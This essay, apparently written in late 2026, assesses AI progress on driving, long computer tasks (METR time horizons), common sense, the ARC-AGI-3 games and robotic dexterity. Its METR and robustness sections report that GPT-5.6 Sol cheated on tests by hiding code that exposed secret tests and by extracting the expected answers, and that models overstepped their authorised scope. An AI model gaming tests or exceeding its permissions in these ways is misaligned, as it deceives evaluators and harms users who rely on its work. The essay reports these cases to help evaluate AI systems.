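Driving is the hardest case to score. It draws on very old skills, such as seeing, judging speed and avoiding collisions, and Erdil expected jobs that rely heavily on perception to be hard to automate. Yet driverless cars were carrying passengers before he wrote. Waymo (2026), the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 20 million in total by February 2026, so a few million took place before 2025.

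Waymo's paid rides doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, and in November a spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million". In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial driverless service on 1 September. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used data from the state regulator to report about 357,000 rides a week in California alone that month. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

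Waymo has also published a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, covering more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the rates as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance.

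These are the company's own analyses, though Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer reviewed and that Waymo reports its crashes to federal safety authorities. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures provide little evidence about how safe they would be on country lanes or in unfamiliar towns. The evidence on injuries is also much stronger than the evidence on deaths, because deaths are rare. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads, so human drivers covering Waymo's distance would be expected to cause only about three.

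AI was driving commercially before it could do most desk jobs, which counts against the forecast. But progress in driving has been slow, which supports it. Waymo began testing on public roads more than fifteen years ago, whereas Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in about fifteen months. Waymo's service is also still small, adding about 50 million miles a quarter, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year.

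Some of the delay in driverless cars has little to do with how hard it is for them to see. A programmer can run a faulty program, watch it fail and fix it, but a driving error can kill someone, so a company has to show that its cars are safe before it removes the driver. It also has to map each new city. Even where the service is open, it has limits. KSAT's *Are driverless cars 'Waymo' or way less expensive?* (2026) describes a test ride to San Antonio's airport that took 31 minutes instead of the usual 15, because Waymo's cars do not use freeways there. Waymo had earlier paused service in the city after a car drove into floodwater, then updated its software to detect flooding better.

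Driving also tests only the half of the paradox that concerns perception. The car has to perceive a great deal, but its only physical actions are steering, accelerating and braking. Waymo's success is evidence that perception can be automated in restricted conditions, but it is almost no evidence about whether manual skills can be.

### Do other factors predict better?

Several rival explanations that don't involve evolution fit the same record. AI may first learn the skills that have plenty of data, those where a computer can check each answer, or those that attract the most money.

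Narayanan suggests that the limit on reasoning may be a shortage of verifiers, meaning ways to get immediate and accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and learn at once which were good. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself. Although Go is a recent skill in evolutionary terms, the program still seems to have needed much more practice than people do. It could get that practice because it could play without limit and have every game scored automatically.

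Erdil accepts part of this. In his 2025 essay, he expects AI to reach human level first in tasks where it has a larger advantage in data and a smaller disadvantage in algorithms. He estimates the algorithmic disadvantage from evolutionary history. A rule with two factors is more realistic but harder to refute, because one factor can always explain a case that the other gets wrong. Testing it requires estimates of both factors before anyone knows the result.

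He is more critical of forecasters who simply extrapolate from what AI can already do. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well where programmers could specify a problem and measure success. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Frey and Osborne were wrong that people would have to write the rules, but they may have been right about measurable success. Erdil points out that a clear specification still makes it easier to train a model by rewarding correct answers.

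Mathematics and programming cannot settle the argument because several explanations fit both. Humans developed these skills recently, there is abundant text to learn them from, much of the work can be checked automatically, and companies have spent heavily on them. Other cases distinguish between the explanations better.

Recognising objects in photographs is an old skill in evolutionary terms, but researchers had gathered many labelled examples of it, and machines learned it quickly once they had the chips. This suggests that the supply of data predicts progress better than a skill's evolutionary age. Evolutionary age also fails to explain why robots can do acrobatics but struggle to pick up a can, since animals were running and leaping long before any of them had hands. Automatic checking offers a simple explanation, because it is much easier to detect in a simulator that a robot has fallen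 over than to judge whether it has packed a bag well. Erdil can reply that his rule of thumb about gaps between people would also have predicted early success at acrobatics, since few people can do a backflip.

It is harder to treat money as an independent cause, because investors tend to back whatever already seems to be working. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, after it had shown that its cars could carry the public. A better test would be a field where spending and data both rise sharply before the skill improves. If robots still handled objects badly after training on as much recorded practice as language models have had text, evolutionary age would be the better explanation. If their handling improved about as fast as computer vision did after 2012, the apparent effect of evolutionary age would look like a side effect of missing data.

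Office work offers a test that does not need robots. Drafting legal strategy, judging whether a program will be easy to maintain and deciding which product to launch are all recent skills in evolutionary terms, but none can be scored quickly and reliably. Erdil's rule suggests that AI should learn them not long after mathematics, given enough data. Narayanan's account suggests a long delay. It also predicts a gap within a single job, where AI does well on code that an automatic test can check and much worse on design decisions that no test covers.

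## How long a computer task can AI carry through alone?

Carrying a task through takes abilities that answering a question does not. Suppose a firm's accounts do not match its bank statement. A chatbot can list the usual causes, but an agent, which is an AI model with tools that let it act on a computer, has to find the cause in this firm's files. It has to plan which accounts to check first and remember which ones it has ruled out. If it imports the same file twice, it has to notice that the totals have doubled and remove the duplicates without deleting genuine entries. If the files do not show whether a payment from the owner was a loan or a gift, it has to ask.

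An agent can fail at any of these points, as Barnett's web-browsing agent did when it kept returning to the same page. An agent has to judge when to ask questions, since it saves nobody any time if it asks about everything and may spend a day on the wrong job if it never asks.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, tries to capture much of this in one number, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length means the time a skilled person needs.

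METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' relevant experience on average and get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and then runs each AI agent on every task six times. Agents usually succeed at the shortest tasks and fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

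P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is exactly one half, so H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, but AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

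The people METR times are also new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. Employees who already knew the code would often finish much sooner.

### From four minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated earlier models' horizons. The first four rows below come from that update, and the last two come from later measurements.

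| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
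| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The horizon grew about 270-fold in three years. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to 20%, which is small compared with that growth.

The widening intervals are a bigger problem. To locate a model's limit, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR could hardly tell where its ability ended. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

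METR then turned to harder tasks. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five of them, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology outlet The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A week on the new set of tasks may not be directly comparable with 16 hours on the old one.

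Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing differ by more than a factor of two. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January update gives the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. The estimates differ partly because they use different starting dates and partly because they use different tasks. The older test gave 109 days for the period since 2024, compared with 89 in the January update.

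Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the November rate and more than three years at the original one.

### How firm are these numbers?

Of the 31 tasks in the January test that METR put at eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample.

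Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculations while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some skilled people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

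Doublings on METR's scale are also not equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and finds that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the early growth in time horizons after GPT-4 took little improvement in the models, and each doubling since has taken more.

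METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, failed for a different reason. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests, and in another Sol extracted source code containing the expected answer.

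METR normally scores such runs as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. R&D World reports that counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, while leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The lowest is the most useful to an employer, because a client who asked for working software gains nothing from an agent that fools the acceptance test.

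### What does a 50% horizon say about reliability?

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is closer to what they need. A rough estimate of it assumes that failure is equally likely in every hour of work. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then work for t hours without failing with probability 0.5^(t/16). Setting this to 0.8 gives t = 16 × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 5.2 hours.

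METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the figure at 4 hours, still well short of 5.2.

Success falls more gently with task length than the simple model of random failures predicts, because tasks of the same length differ greatly. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Some fairly short tasks contain an obstacle that the AI cannot get past, while some long ones contain none.

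Putting Mythos Preview's two horizons into METR's curve gives k of about 0.84. Mythos Preview would then complete about 32% of 40-hour tasks, compared with 18% under the constant-rate model, but it would reach 95% success only on tasks of about half an hour. The 32% and half-hour figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish horizons at 99% because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

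Giving an AI the same task several times helps show whether it failed through bad luck or inability. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The model's average score would be 91% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, but only 62.5% if it always got the same questions right and the rest wrong. Running the agent again and keeping the best answer helps only if the failures come from bad luck and someone can tell which answer is best.

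Small error rates add up over a long job. A worker with a 95% chance of getting each hour right has a 13% chance (0.95^40) of getting through a 40-hour week without an error. But plenty of people make a mistake every day or two and still deliver good work, because they catch most of their mistakes. If this worker notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance that an hour leaves a lasting error falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of a week with no lasting errors rises to 82%.

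By the same arithmetic, horizons could grow very quickly. A lasting-error rate of 5% an hour gives a 50% horizon of about 13.5 hours, and a rate of 0.5% gives 138 hours. An agent that learned to catch nine in ten of its mistakes would have a horizon ten times as long, even if it made as many mistakes as before, and this might look like a sudden leap in ability.

This works only for errors the agent can detect. When a program crashes, the agent can see that something is wrong, but it gets no such signal when a program runs smoothly and calculates the wrong quantity. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in OpenAI's own experience, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix. Some errors, such as sending a client the wrong contract, cannot be undone. METR's tasks are easier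 for agents in these respects because they are clearly specified and, as Witkin notes, rarely penalize a wrong step.

### Tests closer to paid work

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built a test from 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects span 23 categories of remote work, including architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis, and the median one had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges compare it with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

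Manus, the best agent in October 2025, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of the 240. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. These scores are more than a year old and predate Claude Opus 4.5 and all later models in METR's series.

These results are lower than the length of the projects would explain. GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes, so even on the constant-rate model it should have completed about 11% of tasks lasting 11.5 hours, and half the projects were shorter than that. Most of the shortfall must come from the kind of work. METR's tasks mostly involve reading and writing code, while a freelance animator has to watch the video to spot and correct faults, such as a character's coat changing colour halfway through.

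OSWorld 2.0 tests how well agents operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In June 2026 a leading agent fully completed 20.6% of its tasks. Later scores that give partial credit are much higher, but they aren't comparable with that figure. An agent that got nine of ten parts right on every task would score 90% with partial credit but complete no tasks. An agent can also get most steps right and still finish few tasks. If every task took 20 steps and all of them had to be right, an agent that got 92.4% of steps right would finish 20.6% of tasks.

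The companies that build AI agents have begun to publish internal data on how well the agents perform. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

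Naam used such records to estimate 80% horizons for real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for vague requests and faulty tools. The horizons he infers from the models' general benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times newcomers, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster, so METR's task lengths can be much longer than the time a specialist would need. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark horizons would still be three or four times too long.

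### Will the gap close?

Optimists can read the gap as a delay. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other kinds of tasks, including driving and computer use, though from different starting levels and on weaker data. If paid work follows the same path, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate.

OpenAI's records give this some support. In October its agents succeeded on 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours, while in March they had succeeded on 23% of tasks half as long. At a 23% success rate, the length of task they could handle had therefore more than doubled in seven months. The evidence is limited because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and its researchers may have given agents different kinds of tasks as the agents improved.

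Sceptics think the benchmarks leave out what makes jobs hard. Narayanan's point about verifiers applies here, because METR's tasks and much of the training that developers give their models both rely on automatic scoring. Benchmark results can therefore improve while performance on the rest of a job changes little. Lee says the benchmarks omit tasks that depend on other people, goals that shift during the work, and disagreement about whether the result is good. METR itself found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when an automatic test did.

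The November assessment included some of this missing work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, but the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers.

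Naam's strongest evidence is that the gap between real-world and benchmark performance has been widening. At 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short period, but if real-world performance were only lagging behind the benchmarks, the two should have grown at similar rates. His finding is consistent with the rapid gains in the rest of OpenAI's records, which describe a different level of reliability. Agents are quickly getting better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but their reliability on short tasks is improving much more slowly.

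Part of Erdil's premise therefore looks weaker than it did in early 2025. AI no longer conspicuously lacks the ability to work for a long time, at least on computer tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. It is still less dependable on loosely defined work, and companies' own 80% horizons are the best place to look for a change. If those horizons began to double about every four months, the case that benchmarks miss something essential would be much weaker.

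## Does AI still lack common sense?

Common sense was once the standard example of something that comes easily to people but not to machines. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, describes it as what a typical seven-year-old knows about the world, for example that a pen rolled off a table will fall. People rarely write such facts down, because readers already know them. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that this put good machine translation out of reach. His example was "The box was in the pen." To see that "pen" means a child's playpen, a translator has to know that boxes don't fit inside writing pens, and no dictionary contains that fact.

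One response was to write common sense down. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project whose staff typed everyday facts into a database as statements in formal logic. Over four decades they entered tens of millions of them. Cyc could combine statements to draw conclusions. Lenat hoped it would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never did.

In 2011 another computer scientist, Hector Levesque, proposed a test of such knowledge. He called it the Winograd schema challenge, after an example by Terry Winograd in which city councillors refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". Here "they" means the councillors, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know how councillors and demonstrators usually behave. At a contest in 2016 the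 best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing.

Language models passed the test without anyone writing the facts down for them. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers replaced "they" with each candidate and chose the sentence to which the model gave the higher probability. Two Google researchers reached about 64% accuracy this way in 2018. A year later, a model with extra training on similar questions scored 90%.

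Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI suspected that models were exploiting accidental clues in the wording of test questions. They wrote about 44,000 new questions, called WinoGrande, and filtered out those with giveaway patterns. People scored 94%, while the best model at the time scored 79%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5%.

### Everyday knowledge in words

Trick questions stayed hard for AI models for longer. SimpleBench, which the YouTube channel AI Explained released in 2024, contains questions that look like school exercises but depend on noticing something obvious. In one, somebody drops ice cubes into a frying pan minute by minute, and the reader has to say how many whole cubes remain. The question gives numbers that could be added up, but the answer is zero because the pan is hot enough to fry an egg. Nine people averaged about 84%. The best model at the benchmark's release scored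 about 42%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 76% in November 2025.

That score is a year old, and the remaining gap was already small. But a model can answer questions about the world correctly and still fail to act sensibly in it. Claude could already answer most Winograd questions when it spent days wandering in Pokémon's Mount Moon, which is why Erdil counted common sense among the skills that AI would acquire late.

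### Learning an unfamiliar situation

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, builds tests of how well a system copes with something it has never seen. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest test, a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals.

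The score depends on how few moves the player makes. If a good human tester needed h moves to finish a level on first meeting it, and the AI needs a moves, the level scores

(h/a)²

with a cap for an AI that is much faster than people. Taking twice as many moves as the human therefore earns 25%. The foundation stops a model at five times the human number, which would earn 4%. Later levels also count for more, so the first level of a five-level game carries only a fifteenth of the marks. A model that finished just that level in every game, at the limit, would score under 0.3%.

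In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The later models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But in July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The foundation tried out 414 candidates to get its 135 games, and kept only those that met this standard. An ordinary person would not solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

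OpenAI's main complaint was about the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. OpenAI found that this harness also cut off the oldest moves once the record grew long. The model had to work out the game again each turn. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long.

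| Model and games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, easier public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, non-public games, best result | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, non-public games, reasoning turned off | 35.2% | 96.7% |

For GPT-6 Astra, remembering the game mattered more than thinking hard about each move. Its 99.9% score is the fairer one to compare with people's, because people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, as ARC Prize argued in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. News reports often compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those figures come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. On the standard harness, the score rose in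 two months from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, still a very large gain.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it solved. The model described each game in a compact private notation that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

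By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. It lists the earlier GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to that model's score with the Provider Adapter, so the newer scores probably come from that harness too. Smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original test, in which the player works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It scored only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at static puzzles evidently does not bring the ability to explore.

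These scores don't prove that AI can now handle any new situation. The games change only when the player moves, the same move always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and says the games lack the open-endedness of the real world.

Developers may also have trained the models on similar tasks. The foundation believes that they had trained leading models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles resembling its first two tests. During a check, Gemini 3 used the standard colour code of those puzzles in its reasoning, although its instructions did not mention the code. The foundation deliberately made the non-public ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the 25 public ones, but a developer could still have generated thousands of similar games after March. In that case the scores would partly measure skill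 at this kind of game.

Other evidence suggests the skill extends beyond ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed by looking at the screen and beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. Each of these is a single demonstration, as was the Mount Moon episode they replace as evidence.

### Intuitive physics

A third kind of common sense is understanding how the objects one sees behave. Psychologists test it by showing babies impossible events. If a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts, even infants a few months old look longer than they do at an ordinary outcome, which suggests they expected the ball to be there.

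In June 2025 Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta released IntPhys 2, which applies the method to machines. A model has to tell possible events from impossible ones in realistic computer-generated videos. The videos test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape and colour, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. People were almost always right, while most models scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

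Earlier that year Meta researchers had reported a much better result on the original IntPhys, which has simpler scenes. Their model, V-JEPA, had learned only by predicting the missing parts of ordinary videos. They measured how far each video departed from the model's prediction, and in 98% of pairs the impossible video departed further. A version trained on only about a week's worth of video still did better than chance. This bears on Zador's argument that animals inherit much of what they know, because it suggests that a machine can learn at least simple physics from watching. But the failure on IntPhys 2 suggests that this knowledge did not extend to more complicated scenes.

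Models that generate video had a similar weakness. Saman Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed real events, such as objects falling and liquids spreading. They showed the models the opening seconds of each event and compared what the models generated next with what had happened. The best model scored about 30%, where 100% meant matching reality as closely as a second filming of the same event would. OpenAI's Sora scored about 10%, though its videos were among the most realistic-looking.

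All these results date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about today's models. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's second test, went from poor to over 90% in about sixteen months. But intuitive physics could lag for longer, because it depends on learning from video, whereas ARC-AGI-3 removes the difficulty of seeing by presenting each scene as an exact grid. Intuitive physics matters most for robots, which have to predict what an object will do before they touch it.

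### Rare cases and unstated limits

Forecasters who say that AI lacks *robust* common sense usually mean that it doesn't reliably handle unusual situations, which these tests barely cover. For example, a robot waiter that picks up a broken glass should put it down and take another, even if nobody mentioned broken glasses. Each kind of unusual situation is rare, but there are so many kinds that workers meet them often. If a job has 500 kinds and each turns up once in 10,000 tasks, one task in twenty will be unusual, and a worker who does twenty tasks a day will meet about one a day. Average scores can hide this weakness, because an AI that mishandled every unusual task but did the rest correctly would still get 95% of its tasks right.

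Robustness also means doing a task as its author meant it. Someone who asks an assistant to free up disk space expects it to keep the family photographs without being told. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But good behaviour in one version evidently does not guarantee it in the next. Later that September, OpenAI held back its next model, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

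This may not be a lack of common sense. A model may fail to predict that its user would object, or it may be able to predict the objection but go ahead because its training rewarded finishing the task. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its submissions to expose METR's secret tests. More knowledge of the world would help with the first problem but not with the second, which depends on what developers reward. The two look much the same to an employer, and both are reasons to keep a person checking.

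### Will the remaining gaps close?

Narayanan thinks open-ended reasoning is still unsolved. In his essay for AI as Normal Technology, he speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities beneath it. His example is IBM's Watson, which excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in real settings that differed from its training. He also suggests two limits unrelated to brains. One is the lack of quick feedback, and the other is that AI in medicine cannot reason beyond what medical research has discovered.

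The opposing view is based on AI having mastered each test that sceptics pointed to, first Winograd schemas, then abstract puzzles, then unfamiliar games. AI has also mastered newer tests faster. Winograd scores took about eight years to reach 90%. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years. Models took about sixteen months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

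This record is impressive but biased, because it includes only gaps that somebody has turned into an automatically scored test. It omits gaps that nobody can score, such as an inability to judge whether a client will be offended. Building a test also supplies the feedback that Narayanan thinks is missing, since developers can then generate similar problems and train on them. New tests are biased in the opposite direction, because their designers look for tasks that current models fail, which makes AI look worse than it is.

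Before GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation took a position between these two. It argued that AI can automate a field when the model already knows enough about it and can get exact feedback on its answers, and that both the knowledge and the feedback are expensive to provide. Companies would close the gaps one at a time, starting with the most profitable. On this view, common sense would arrive gradually, and the forecast that it comes late would stay true in many small fields long after it had proved false in programming.

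GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 fits all three positions, because the test is unfamiliar but also has fixed rules and clear feedback. A better test would give existing models a new kind of task that developers could not have trained them on, with people judging the results instead of an automatic score. METR came close to this when it asked models to design useful tests of AI, and the models failed. That was one task, and nobody has repeated the experiment across enough kinds of work to know whether the failure is typical.

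## Why is handling objects hard for robots?

Dexterity is the third skill that the forecast expects AI to master late. Taking one towel from a pile shows the difficulty. A person glances at the pile, pinches an edge and pulls, usually without thinking about it. A robot has to turn a camera image into finger movements, and it can fail at every stage.

### From camera image to finger force

To pick a towel from a pile, a robot must first find an edge to grip, but the camera shows only the top of the pile, and the edge may be under a fold. Six numbers describe a brick's position and orientation, but a towel can crumple in endlessly many ways, so no short list of numbers describes its shape. As the gripper closes, it also blocks the camera's view of the cloth it is about to touch.

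The hand also has to reach the object accurately. If an arm is one degree off at the shoulder, a hand 60 centimetres away misses by about a centimetre. Factory arms are far more precise than that when someone has programmed the target in advance, but robots that judge the target from images are not. Benjie Holson, a roboticist whom Brooks quotes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), guessed from videos that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is enough for handling towels, but a charging plug has to line up with its socket to within a fraction of a millimetre. People do this largely by feel, putting the plug roughly in place, noticing when it catches on the rim and sliding it until it drops in.

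The fingers also have to press with the right force. Two fingers can hold up an object of weight W if

2 × μ × N ≥ W

where N is the force from each finger and μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the surfaces grip each other. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.1, each needs 15, and too much force will break a thin glass. A camera cannot measure μ. With towels, the fingers also have to hold the top one without dragging along the one beneath. In People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the manager of Aitu, a company that makes robots for garment factories, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu. It deforms under too much force and slips away under too little.

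Small errors then grow. If the fingers catch the towel slightly off centre, a corner droops, and the next movement starts from an arrangement that may not be in the robot's training examples. That makes another error more likely, which takes the robot further from anything it has practised. At 50 commands a second, a robot carries out 1,000 in 20 seconds. If each command had a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting such a series of errors, and the robot never recovered, it would fail nearly one 20-second attempt in ten. A person who feels the cloth slip tightens their grip, often without thinking about it.

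### Why are backflips easier?

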